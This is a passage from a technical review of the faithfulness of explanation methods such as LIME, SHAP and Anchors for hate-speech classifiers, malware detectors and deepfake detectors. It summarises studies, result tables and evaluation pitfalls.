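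LIME-LLM, published in January 2026, has a large language model replace words where LIME deletes them. The language model writes 20 versions of each text, half meant to keep the classifier's label and half meant to change it. For each version, the method chooses which words to keep, and the language model replaces the others so that the text still reads naturally. For "you absolute idiot", a version that keeps the label might be "you complete idiot", and one that changes it might be "you absolute legend". In versions meant to change the label, the instructions forbid replacing important words with synonyms, because swapping "idiot" for "fool" would not change the label. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but measures how close each version is to the original by meaning as well as by shared words.

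Mihaila and colleagues tested explanations on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, 50 sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and 50 ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They measured how often the explanations ranked a word that people had marked above one that they hadn't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5.

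| Method | HateXplain | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.336 | 0.510 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.521 | 0.529 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.579 | 0.665 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.480 | 0.439 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.627 | 0.681 | 0.598 |

LLiMe is an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the whole text. This changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell which word caused a change in score. LLiMe also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases. A moderation team using any method of this kind would have to check that its language model would rewrite abusive text.

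LIME's results on the posts and the ungrammatical sentences are far worse than random. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to nonsensical text, saying that a post makes no sense once a slur is removed. But unreliable scores should produce weights close to random and a result near 0.5. A result of 0.255 means that LIME systematically ranked the marked words below the others.

LIME's low scores may come from its settings. By default, the LIME package explains the label numbered 1. That label means "acceptable" in the public version of CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, yet the test included only unacceptable sentences and hateful or offensive posts. If Mihaila and colleagues kept this default, LIME explained the wrong label, and the words that counted most towards the right one would have ranked last. Reversing the ranking for CoLA would turn 0.255 into 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. In the film-review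 sentences, the mistake would affect only the negative half, which would fit a score of about 0.5 there. The paper also gives the kernel width as 0.75, while the package's default for text is 25. At 0.75, a copy of a ten-word comment with one word missing would have almost no influence on the explanation. Until somebody checks these settings and repeats the comparison, it is weak evidence that LIME-LLM is better than LIME.

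LIME-LLM's gains over SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not depend on LIME's settings, but they are gains in agreement with people. A language model has already learned which words people find hateful. LIME-LLM also favours words that seem important when it chooses what to replace, and the researchers refined its instructions on examples with marked words. All of this could increase agreement without bringing the explanation closer to the classifier's reasons. The replacements also affect what a weight means. If "legend" replaces "idiot", the weight reflects the added praise as well as the lost insult.

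The results also depend on the language model. The scores in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 the HateXplain score fell to 0.550, below Integrated Gradients, and with Gemini 3 Flash it rose to 0.659. Claude took about 23 seconds per explanation, writing all 20 versions in a single request.

### The missing tests of Anchors

None of the studies above tested Anchors, though Mihaila and colleagues cite it. *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model Agnostic Methods* (2023) describes Anchors alongside LIME and SHAP and criticizes it for not specifying how to resolve conflicts between rules, but does not test it on hateful text. The closest evidence comes from film and restaurant reviews, where Lopardo and colleagues found that Anchors' rules for very confident decisions were partly arbitrary.

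Agreement with annotators would not be a fair test of Anchors, because a rule may need only one of the three insults in a comment. Empty rules could also be common for comments classified as non-toxic, because removing words rarely makes such a comment toxic. An empty rule would not help a moderator understand why the classifier had missed an abusive comment.

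## How faithful are explanations of malware classifiers?

The most thorough tests of explanations for malware detectors cover those that read a fixed list of a file's properties or its code. Detectors that read behaviour logs have mainly been studied through worked examples, which show what LIME's output looks like but not whether it is right.

### API calls treated as words

The network in *MalDetConv* turns each API call in a log into a row of numbers. It slides filters over neighbouring calls to pick out short patterns, then reads those patterns in both directions to relate events further apart. On a balanced set of 2,570 Windows programs, it correctly classified 96.1% of the held-out files when given 100 calls per file and 93.8% when given 20.

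LIME's output for a file shows the scores for "benign" and "malicious", a list of calls with their weights, and the log itself with the influential calls highlighted. For one malicious file, the five calls that counted most towards "malicious" were CreateToolhelp32Snapshot, Process32FirstW, Process32NextW, NtOpenProcess and NtDelayExecution. A Windows program uses the first three, in that order, to take a snapshot of the running processes, read the first entry, and then read the rest one at a time. NtOpenProcess gives the program access to a process, and NtDelayExecution makes it wait. Malware may list processes to check whether it is in a sandbox or to choose a process to inject code into. Task managers also list processes, so these calls are a reason to look closer at a file but don't prove that it is malicious.

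The explanation leaves out the order of these calls, so the analyst has to supply it. By default, LIME represents a log by a row with one entry for each distinct call. Two logs with the same calls in a different order have the same row, so LIME's linear model must give them the same score, even if the network scores them differently. If the network reacted only when all three listing calls were present, LIME would give each call about a quarter of the joint effect, by Garreau and Mardaoui's formula. The analyst would see three moderately suspicious calls, with no sign that the network reacts only to the combination.

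Deleting calls also puts calls next to each other that were originally far apart. When LIME removes every Process32NextW from a log, the network's filters may therefore react to a pattern that the program never produced. LIME can instead treat each position as a separate feature and replace a removed call with a placeholder, which would keep the other calls in place. But a log of 100 calls would then have 100 features, and a list of single weights still could not represent a pattern like "open a process, then wait".

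*MalDetConv* presents its explanations as examples and does not test their faithfulness, although it acknowledges that LIME can be unstable and ignores correlations between features. Testing would be worthwhile because a classifier of behaviour logs can easily reach correct answers by relying on spurious correlations. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites a detailed analysis which found that many such classifiers had learned spurious correlations and failed to generalise to real-world data.

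### Logs drawn as pictures

In *To believe or not to believe*, Chen, Yagemann and Downing (2019) converted behaviour logs into images so that they could adapt a network pretrained on photographs and explain it with the image version of LIME. They then traced the highlighted patches back to the program and asked whether the result made sense to a security expert.

Their first detector looked for malicious PDF files. The researchers opened each file in Adobe Acrobat Reader and recorded the blocks of code that the processor ran. Whenever the program jumped to an address computed while it was running, a helper network trained only on harmless files tried to predict the next block. Each correct prediction became a white pixel in an image, and each wrong one became a black pixel. The detector separated 1,249 harmless recordings from 1,314 recordings of the pdfka malware family, with 100% accuracy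 on the test files.

For one pdfka file, LIME highlighted several spots in a long black streak. At that point in the recording, the program made the same call several hundred times in a row, inside the part of Acrobat Reader that handles TIFF images. That code had a well-known vulnerability, which online reports connect with pdfka. The same pattern appeared in all the pdfka recordings and in none of the harmless ones. The researchers also made harmless PDFs containing TIFF images, and none produced the pattern.

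This is better evidence than an expert's impression of one picture, because the researchers checked the pattern against the whole dataset. It shows that LIME pointed to something that separates the two classes. But other parts of the picture might separate them just as well, and the researchers did not report erasing the streak and rerunning the detector, which would have shown whether the detector depended on the streak.

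Their other detectors classified Windows programs, 13,394 of them malicious and 5,772 harmless, from two minutes of API calls in a sandbox. One kind of picture showed which calls a program made at all, another showed how often it made them, and another showed them in sequence. All three detectors were about 95% accurate. (Always answering "malicious" would have been right about 70% of the time.)

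With the pictures of which calls occurred, LIME highlighted calls related to encryption and web traffic for one malicious sample. Malware often uses both to communicate with its operators, but web browsers use them too. Chen and colleagues concluded that their harmless examples probably included too few programs like browsers, which is useful for a developer to know.

The sequence pictures were much harder to interpret. For a harmless program, LIME highlighted large areas with frequent calls to search for files and look up functions, neither of which indicates a harmless program or a malicious one. For a malicious program it highlighted almost everything, and the researchers suspected that the model had memorised the sample. (The paper is inconsistent about the pictures of call frequency. Its abstract describes their explanations as ambiguous, but the results section says that they gave insights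 similar to those from the pictures of which calls occurred.)

An ambiguous explanation could be accurate, if the model had memorised the sample, or it could be a side effect of the patches. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels of similar colour often belong to the same object, so it makes sense to remove them together. In a picture of API calls, the colours are arbitrary labels, and a patch may combine unrelated calls. Experts cannot distinguish these possibilities by judging how plausible the explanation is.

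### One app, five explanations

The 2020 Android study by Fan and colleagues tested LIME, Anchors, SHAP and two other black-box methods, LORE and LEMNA. LORE creates altered copies of the input with a genetic algorithm, fits a decision tree to them and reads a rule from the tree. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models instead of a single one.

The researchers used five collections of Android malware from 2010 to 2018, each with 1,260 to 9,133 apps, and 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They trained on about half of the apps and tested on the rest. The main classifier, a random forest of 100 trees, detected malware with an F1 score between 0.96 and 0.98. A separate forest for each collection correctly sorted about 81% to 98% of the malware into families.

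For the app whose largest LIME weight went to a call that reads the subscriber's identity, Anchors returned a rule with seven conditions:

| Feature | Condition |
|---|---|
| Call that builds part of a screen | absent |
| Call that reads the subscriber's identity | present |
| Call that responds to a tap on a drop-down menu | absent |
| Permission to read the phone's state | present |
| Call that reads the size of the display | absent |
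| Call that opens a web page inside the app | absent |
| Call that fills a pop-up window | absent |

Only two of the seven conditions describe something the app does, so an analyst looking for the suspicious code would find nothing for the other five. The rule may still be accurate. Anchors tests a rule on copies of the app whose remaining features are filled in from other apps, and many harmless apps have ordinary screens and menus. If the rule fixed only the two suspicious features, the copies would often include interface code, and the forest would presumably classify many of them as benign.

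A lack of interface code might be a real sign of malware that works in the background. It might also be an artefact of comparing old malware collections with apps from Google Play, as in the experiment by Arp and colleagues, where the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. A developer cannot tell which is true from the rule alone, but can use it to decide what to check.

The other explanations of the same app also differed. LORE's rule had four conditions, none of them in the anchor. The permission to read text messages had a small positive weight towards "malware" in LIME (0.011), a larger one in LEMNA (0.255) and a negative one in SHAP (-0.085). Some disagreement is expected, since a rule and a list of weights describe different things. But LIME and SHAP are both meant to measure how much a feature contributed to the score, and an analyst cannot use both weights when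 they have opposite signs.

On a scale where 1 means identical features, the average similarity between the five methods' explanations across all the apps was below 0.3 on every dataset. If two explanations each list five features, a similarity of 0.3 means they share one or two.

### Stability and malware families

When Fan and colleagues compared the explanations of nearly identical forests, LIME was the most stable method on four of the five detection datasets, scoring about 0.85, and SHAP scored slightly lower. Anchors, LORE and LEMNA scored below 0.6. The results were similar when the forests had the same number of trees and differed only in their random seed.

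LORE's explanations sometimes contradicted each other. For one app, the rule for the forest with 99 trees required the call that sends a text message to be absent, while the rule for the forest with 100 trees required it to be present. Since a rule has to be true of the app it explains, at least one of these was wrong.

Fan and colleagues attribute the instability to the explanation methods rather than to the forests, whose ten most informative features were nearly the same. That is reasonable for the forests in general, although two forests with the same overall ranking can still treat a particular app differently. Anchors can also vary for a reason that does not apply to LEMNA. Several rules can be precise enough for the same app, and the one that Anchors finds depends on its random samples. Two different anchors can therefore both be true, but this does little to help an analyst who gets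 a different one each time.

The table shows Fan and colleagues' robustness scores, averaged over 36 malware families and based on the top five features of each explanation.

| Method | Similarity within a family | Similarity between families | Robustness (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| SHAP | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
| Anchors | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 |
| LORE | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
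| LEMNA | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 |

LIME's explanations of two apps in the same family typically shared four of their top five features, while Anchors' shared fewer than two. Comparing only five conditions does not explain Anchors' low score. Its rules for this dataset had 14.3 conditions on average, so the top five leave out most of a typical rule, but its robustness hardly changed when the researchers compared up to 20.

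LIME's advantage may partly come from its settings. If Fan and colleagues kept the package's default kernel, which is very wide for 295 features, LIME's explanations would tend to reflect the forest's general behaviour. That behaviour hardly changes between 99 trees and 100, or between two apps of one family, so the explanations would be stable and robust but less specific to each app. In one dataset, permission to read the phone's state was among the features that changed the label for 97% of malicious apps with LIME and 30% with Anchors.

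### Changed labels and running times

LIME did best in the label-flip test. Anchors did about as well as SHAP at detection, even though the test is poorly suited to rules. In the smallest detection dataset, altering LIME's top five features changed the label for 71% of the malicious apps, and the call that reads the subscriber's identity was among the features responsible in every one of those apps. The other 29% kept their label, so the five features did not fully explain how those apps were classified.

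The researchers also compared LIME's features with experts' descriptions of three malware families. One family, fakeinst, pretends to install other apps and secretly sends text messages to expensive numbers. LIME's features for it included the permissions to send text messages and install packages. The match is plausible, but the comparison covered only three chosen families, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that even experts cannot reliably identify every malicious behaviour in a sample.

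Running times differed far more than the other results:

| Method | Average seconds per app, across ten datasets |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.5–1.6 |
| SHAP | 0.1–4.5 |
| LEMNA | 2.1–2.6 |
| Anchors | 51.8–156.1 |
| LORE | 71.3–216.4 |

Anchors and LORE took nearly two months to explain all the apps, and the researchers concluded that they were unsuitable for malware analysis. That conclusion is fair for anyone who wants to explain every alert from a busy detector, but too strong for an analyst who is investigating a single file and can wait two minutes for an explanation.

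The methods ranked almost the same in repeat tests on three other kinds of classifier, including a small neural network. LIME had good robustness on these classifiers only when its explanations had fewer than five features.

### Four neural networks

Fan and colleagues tested only methods that don't use the classifier's internals, whereas Warnecke and colleagues included three that do. Gradients measures how much the classifier's score responds to a tiny change in each feature. Integrated Gradients adds up those responses along a path from an empty input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the features.

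The researchers rebuilt four neural networks from earlier work. Drebin+ detects Android malware from an app's listed properties, which give thousands of possible features. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, such as the number of fonts. DAMD reads the raw instructions of an Android app, up to about 520,000 of them. VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in short pieces of source code, not for malware. The networks were between 91% and 99% accurate.

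The table gives the area under each method's descriptive-accuracy curve. A lower value is better because it means the network's score fell faster as the researchers removed the top-ranked features.

| Network | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
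| DAMD | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.625 |

LIME was the best black-box method on all four networks, but on the three malware detectors it was worse than every white-box method, although Gradients was nearly as poor on DAMD. On VulDeePecker, LIME was level with Integrated Gradients. LIME chooses features by setting them to zero, which is also how the test evaluates them. This gave LIME an advantage, so its worse results on the malware detectors are fairly convincing. The comparison did not include random removal, which He and colleagues later found could beat real explanations of an Android malware detector. The table therefore ranks the methods but does not show how much better than chance any of them is.

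The strongest evidence against LIME's faithfulness comes from its explanations of DAMD. Removing the instructions that LIME ranked highest barely changed the score, so the ranking explained almost nothing about the decision. LIME estimated weights for up to half a million instructions from only 500 altered copies of an app. Two runs on the same app shared, on average, only two of their top 50 instructions, an overlap of 0.04.

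On the other networks, LIME's overlap between runs was 0.45 to 0.48, so about half of the top ten features changed each time. A large number of features cannot be the only cause of this instability, since Mimicus+ has just 135. The white-box methods are deterministic, so they gave the same explanation every time.

Integrated Gradients also produced shorter explanations. On DAMD, it marked almost every instruction as irrelevant, and the few that remained strongly affected the score. An analyst could read those few, but could do little with weights spread over thousands of instructions. For one app, LEMNA gave substantial importance to 2,048 instructions and LRP to 14.

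Someone who cannot see a network's weights may still be able to use a white-box method by applying it to a copy of the network. Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks to copy the outputs of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, then applied LRP to the copies. The top ten features overlapped with those LRP found for the original networks by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+, even when the copy had a different number of layers. They consider this a good alternative to black-box methods, but it requires a very large number of queries and explains the copy rather than the original network.

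### Harmless files and empty explanations

LIME can only learn which features matter if changing them changes the classifier's answer. Warnecke and colleagues found that for benign files, the answer often stays the same. A few features can make an app look malicious, so removing them changes its label to benign, but removing features from a benign app hardly ever changes its label to malicious.

They counted how often at least 5% of a sample's altered copies got the opposite label, a share they found was sometimes enough for a usable explanation. About 97% of the malicious apps in Drebin+ met this condition, but only about a quarter to a third of the benign ones did. In DAMD, between 3% and 6% of the benign apps met it. (The paper gives different figures in different places.) Across the four systems, about 30% of the samples did not meet it.

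An empty explanation matters most when the detector has called malware harmless, because an analyst who finds the file will want to know why the detector missed it. Black-box methods help least in these cases. Anchors is unlikely to help either, since it would often return an empty rule for such a file.

The problem may be milder for LIME than these figures suggest, because the standard package fits the classifier's score and not just its label. If removing a feature raises the probability of malware from 0.01 to 0.04, LIME can fit that difference even though the label stays the same. But the weights would be tiny, and a little noise could change their order.

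### Artefacts in the training data

Explanations were better at showing what the networks had learned from their data. Warnecke and colleagues report artefacts in all four systems, but in their detailed discussion they name artefacts in only three.

The two features that pushed Mimicus+ most strongly towards "malicious" were counts of JavaScript elements. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious PDF files and 6% of the benign ones, so it is a real sign of malware. But a detector that depends so heavily on it would be easy to evade. Other influential features made no sense as signs of malware, such as the number of trailer sections and the number of page boxes in US letter size.

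Drebin+ treated three features as signs that many apps were harmless: touchscreen support, an entry in the phone's app launcher and permission to use the internet. Malicious apps often have all three. The features it treated as signs of malware were much more sensible, such as permission to send text messages. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that it had overfitted to its training examples.

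The researchers describe no artefact in DAMD. The instructions most relevant to its predictions belonged to malicious functions. In the GoldDream family, for example, they came from code that intercepts text messages and phone calls and stores the details to send to a server. All the GoldDream apps contained the same sequence, and LRP and Integrated Gradients both found it. LIME's top features had almost no effect on the score, so the choice of method can determine whether an analyst learns anything from an explanation.

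In a more recent example, Ali (2026) trained classifiers on 618 features of 2,000 Windows files from EMBER, a public collection, for the master's thesis *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System*. The best, a boosted-tree model, was 97% accurate. SHAP ranked the date on which a program was built as the top feature for all three conventional classifiers, and LIME did so for two of them. Malware authors often falsify this date, which would make it a legitimate clue. It could also be an artefact if the malicious and harmless files came from different periods. The explanations cannot settle this, but training and testing on malicious and harmless files from the same months would.

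Apart from the build date, LIME and SHAP mostly disagreed. They shared two features for the random forest, one for the boosted trees and none for logistic regression. They differed partly because Ali applied LIME to six files per model and averaged SHAP over 200. But anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression model, so it would be easy to check whether LIME's or SHAP's list was more accurate for that model.

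### Where the two comparisons agree

The Android study favours LIME, while Warnecke and colleagues, who studied neural networks, recommend white-box methods. These conclusions are compatible because LIME beat the other black-box methods in both studies, and only Warnecke and colleagues tested white-box ones. They also recommend LIME when nobody can see inside the network.

The two studies differ most on LIME's stability. Fan and colleagues changed the forest slightly each time, which should make their test harder, but Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME far fewer altered copies than its default. Their low scores may be due as much to the number of copies as to LIME itself, and an analyst can check this by running LIME twice on the same file with more copies.

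SHAP's results also differed between the two studies. It was about as stable as LIME in the Android study, but much less stable than LIME on some of the four neural networks that Warnecke and colleagues tested. In the removal test, it did worst of all the methods on three of those networks. Implementations of SHAP vary, and the general version used by Warnecke and colleagues relies on random samples, as LIME does.

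The advice to prefer white-box methods does not apply to every detector. Integrated Gradients needs a network with gradients, which random forests and boosted trees lack. Tree models remain common for detecting Windows malware. Saul and colleagues use one as a standard detector for comparison, and Ali's best classifier was also a tree model. Neither study compared Anchors with a white-box method, so Anchors' place in the overall ranking is unknown.

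### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The detectors and much of the malware in both studies are now several generations old. Recent tests of explanations in security mostly use network intrusion detectors, which classify records of internet traffic. These closely resemble malware detectors that use a list of app features, but the results may not transfer exactly.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared four explanation methods on neural networks trained on four traffic datasets. Each method's score was the correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of replacing that feature with its average value, where higher is better. SHAP averaged 0.63, Integrated Gradients 0.57, DeepLIFT (another white-box method) 0.51 and LIME 0.28. Integrated Gradients also beat LIME on neural networks in the 2020 result, but SHAP ranked near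 the bottom there.

The study also used versions of the methods that take the rules of network protocols into account. For LIME, this meant sampling the altered records differently and repairing them. Its average on the neural networks fell to -0.07, so the weights no longer had any useful relation to the features' effects. Integrated Gradients fell to 0.43, while SHAP hardly changed. Because the sampling and the repair changed together, it is unclear which caused LIME's drop. The drop is unexpected, since more realistic copies ought to help LIME. It may reflect the unrealistic replacements used in the test as much as a fault in LIME's weights.

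LIME's stability again depended on the data. It returned the same top features on every run in six of the twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, and all six involved the same two datasets. An analyst therefore cannot know whether LIME will be stable on a particular detector without testing it there.

*Extending XReason* (2025) compared LIME and SHAP with formal explanations, which use logical reasoning about the model to find features that provably guarantee its answer. LIME's ranking had an average correlation of 0.18 with the formal one, ranging from -0.70 to 0.72 across records, and SHAP's average was 0.14. These averages are low, but the formal ranking is a rough standard because it puts every feature in the explanation joint first and all the others joint second, so no detailed ranking could match it perfectly. Several different sets of features can also guarantee the same answer.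 Anchors also looks for sufficient features, so it would have been the natural method to test against formal explanations, but the paper tested only LIME and SHAP.

Some researchers now make use of this instability. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) sorts suspected malware by the traces it leaves in a computer's memory, and treats a file differently if the explanation of its prediction is unstable. This is a sensible use of a weak signal, provided that nobody assumes a stable explanation is correct. *EGAMA-RC* also cautions that such explanations do not prove what makes a file malicious.

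### Rules that analysts can run

Saul and colleagues instead start with the reasons for a verdict and build the detector from them. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the sandbox report of a malicious program and asked it to identify the malicious behaviour and write a detection rule for each part. One rule might look for a particular change to the system's settings. Anyone can run such a rule on other files, which makes it similar to an anchor, except that its precision is measured on real programs instead of altered copies of one input.

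The check was necessary. Gemini mistook one harmless program for malware, partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Used as a detection rule, this behaviour flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs (2.3%), so it was not a reliable sign of malware. The researchers discarded every rule that failed to run properly or flagged any harmless program in the first month of data, and kept 8,648 of 13,998 rules.

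They then grouped similar rules, and labelled a program benign if it matched no groups and malicious if it matched more than six. In both cases the rule matches are a complete and faithful explanation, because they alone determine the label. When a program matched one to six groups, the language model decided from the report, and its reasons would need testing like any other explanation.

The full system takes a majority vote between the rules, the language model and a tree model that reads the file without running it. It caught 96.4% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless programs, compared with 93.6% and 0.10% for the tree model alone. A year after training, the tree model's F1 score had fallen from 0.975 to 0.91, while the combined system's had not changed. But if the tree model and the language model outvote the rules, the rules do not explain the verdict, and an analyst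 would again need a method like LIME to find out what led to the tree model's vote.

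## How faithful are explanations of detectors of manipulated images?

LIME did better than four other methods in the largest test on a detector of manipulated faces. An older version of that test ranked the methods differently on the same detector, so the result depends heavily on how the test works. Only one study covers Anchors, and it did not measure faithfulness in any standard way.

### LIME on a face

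In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024), Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues built their detector by further training a version of EfficientNetV2, an image-recognition network, on FaceForensics++. This dataset contains 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 fakes made with four methods. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace a person's face, the first with a neural network and the second with computer graphics. Face2Face transfers one person's expressions to another, and NeuralTextures changes the expression around the mouth.

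A program finds the face in a video frame and cuts out a box 1.3 times its size, which keeps some of the background. LIME divides this picture into about 50 patches with SLIC, makes 2,000 copies with random patches blanked out, and fits its weights in the usual way. The software then outlines or colours the patches with the largest positive weights.

Explanation methods can highlight quite different parts of the same face, and nobody can tell by looking which method is right. *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models* (Gowrisankar and Thing, 2023) shows three explanations of the XceptionNet detector's output for one genuine face. LIME highlighted part of the hair. Grad-CAM, a white-box method that uses the gradients in one of the network's later layers, highlighted the nose. SOBOL, a black-box method that hides parts of the image to varying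 degrees and measures how much each part contributes to the variation in the score, highlighted the left eye.

### Damaged faces can look more fake

Gowrisankar and Thing found that removal tests, the obvious way to check explanations, do not work on these detectors. They took fakes of the DeepFakes kind, 84% of which XceptionNet had detected, and replaced the 15% of pixels that each of five explanation methods ranked highest. The replacements were zeros, random values or a blur. If the explanations were faithful, XceptionNet should then have detected fewer fakes, but it detected more with all five methods. Replacing the 15 highest-ranked patches had the same effect.

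A test in the opposite direction gave no better results. The researchers blurred each face completely and then restored the 15% of pixels that the explanation ranked as most important. XceptionNet classified every blurred DeepFakes face as genuine, and restoring the pixels did not change this for any of the five explanation methods. On Celeb-DF, another set of fake videos, XceptionNet detected 74.8% of the blurred fakes. Restoring the pixels lowered this to 20.6% for SOBOL and raised it to 97.2% for RISE, which blanks out random areas and averages the results.

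A detector of manipulated faces looks for signs of tampering, and a test that replaces part of a face adds new ones. Depending on what fills the replaced part, the detector may rate the picture as more likely to be manipulated or no longer detect the original forgery.

### Attacking the highlighted patches

Tsigos and colleagues therefore add faint noise to the highlighted patches instead of removing them. They start with a fake that the detector has correctly classified, and select the one, two or three patches that an explanation ranks highest. A search procedure tests random changes to those patches and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score for "genuine". No colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The search stops when the detector classifies the face as genuine, or after 50 rounds. The better an explanation identifies the patches that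 matter most, the more often the noise should fool the detector.

The researchers used 1,270 pictures of each kind of fake, ten frames from each of 127 videos. Besides LIME, SOBOL, RISE and SHAP, they tested Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. The table shows how many fakes the detector still caught after the attack on the top three patches. A lower number indicates a more faithful explanation.

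| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% |
| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |

LIME came first in 11 of the 12 combinations of fake type and number of patches. SHAP was slightly better in the other, FaceSwap with three patches. LIME also came first in 11 of 12 cases on sufficiency, the researchers' term for how far the detector's score fell. Higher sufficiency is better here, unlike in the ERASER measure of the same name.

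With three patches on DeepFakes or NeuralTextures, LIME's lead is large. With only one patch, it leads the next best method by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. One point is about 13 of the 1,270 pictures, many of which are neighbouring frames of the same video, and the paper gives no margins of error. So there is only weak evidence that LIME is better than SOBOL at finding the single most important patch.

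The comparison also lacks a random baseline, in which the attack would target three patches chosen by chance. LIME had an advantage because it computes its weights for the same SLIC patches that the attack uses. The other methods produce a map of the face in their own units, and the researchers average that map over each patch. This averaging could hide a small area that a method had correctly found, such as the corner of the mouth.

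The test uses noise to find where the detector is easiest to fool, but an examiner wants to know where it found the evidence of forgery. These may also be different places. A patch of cheek might contain nothing suspicious, yet a little noise there might add enough signs of a genuine face to change the verdict.

### The older test ranks the methods differently

Gowrisankar and Thing designed the first version of this attack, but they explain the detector's verdict on a genuine picture instead of a fake. They divide the face into 100 patches, rank them by their importance to that verdict, and add noise only to the top-ranked patch in the fake made from the picture. For example, if the area around the nose convinced the detector that the original was genuine, changing that area in the fake ought to make the fake pass too.

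On XceptionNet, LIME came last of five methods for all three kinds of fake tested. After the attack that used LIME's patch, the detector still caught 61.6% of the DeepFakes pictures, compared with 32.3% when Grad-CAM chose the patch. These results were for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, but the network had been trained on 299 by 299. At that size, LIME moved up to fourth, and Grad-CAM's lead over it shrank from 29 points to 11.

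LIME's results on the other detectors were mixed. On MesoNet, a smaller network with a separate version for each kind of fake, LIME ranked first for Face2Face, second for FaceSwap and fourth for DeepFakes. It ranked third with XceptionNet on Celeb-DF.

Tsigos and colleagues ran both versions of the attack on their own detector, using 150 pictures for each of four kinds of manipulation. Under their version, LIME was best for all four. Under the older version, SOBOL was best for three of the four. LIME came last for DeepFakes, fourth for Face2Face and FaceSwap, and second for NeuralTextures. They prefer their version because a user wants to know why the detector flagged a picture, and because it doesn't need the original, which an examiner rarely has.

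With Grad-CAM++ and RISE, attacks guided by explanations of the genuine face were more successful than those guided by explanations of the fake, for all four kinds of fake. It seems that noise can flip the detector's verdict by adding signs of genuineness as well as by hiding signs of forgery, and neither version of the test separates these two effects.

In both versions, Tsigos and colleagues use only fakes that the detector caught. The results therefore don't show how faithful the explanations are when the detector flags a genuine picture or passes a fake, the cases that examiners worry about most.

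### Noise in place of blank patches

If blank patches spoil the removal test, they may also spoil LIME, which learns its weights from faces with blank patches. To avoid this, Tsigos and colleagues proposed in 2025 to fill the patches with parts of a noisy copy of the face that the detector classifies as genuine. They tried this with LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE, on the same detector and pictures as in 2024.

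The table shows the share of fakes that the detector still caught, averaged over all 12 combinations of fake type and number of attacked patches. It also shows the time needed to explain one picture.

| Method | Fakes still caught, usual filling | Fakes still caught, noisy filling | Seconds, usual filling | Seconds, noisy filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 54.8% | 44.3% | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| SHAP | 64.5% | 50.4% | 2.6 | 18.7 |
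| SOBOL | 61.0% | 54.1% | 0.4 | 16.9 |
| RISE | 74.0% | 69.8% | 1.8 | 18.8 |

LIME improved in all 12 combinations, by up to 18.5 points, and remained the best method. SHAP gained the most on average. RISE improved on DeepFakes and NeuralTextures but got worse on Face2Face and FaceSwap, in one case by 16 points. SOBOL also got slightly worse on Face2Face with one, two and three attack patches, although the researchers describe RISE as the only method with mixed results.

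Producing the noisy face takes 16 to 17 seconds whichever method uses it, so the fastest methods slow down the most in relative terms. The delay hardly matters for a single picture in an investigation, but it would be noticeable for a platform explaining thousands of flagged pictures a day.

The gains are probably smaller than they look. The new filling and the test use the same search procedure, with the same limit on how much a colour may change. The modified LIME looks for patches where this kind of noise lowers the score, and the test then rewards it for finding them. The researchers argue that the two steps don't overlap, because one changes the whole face and the other only a few patches. This prevents reuse of the same noise, but the test still isn't independent. A fairer check would use a different kind of change, such as pasting in the matching patch from the genuine video, which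 FaceForensics++ contains.

Tsigos and colleagues also compare the highlighted areas with the manipulated ones on four example faces. In the 2024 paper, LIME highlights the altered mouth and chin in the NeuralTextures example. In the 2025 paper, LIME misses the chin in a NeuralTextures example, but the modified version of LIME finds it. Four faces are too few to settle much, and a good match would only show that the explanation is plausible.

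### Fakes from unfamiliar generators

Apart from the Celeb-DF test, all of these results come from detectors tested on the kinds of fakes they were trained on. On other kinds of fakes, a detector may perform little better than chance, and Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that explanations can fail along with the detector.

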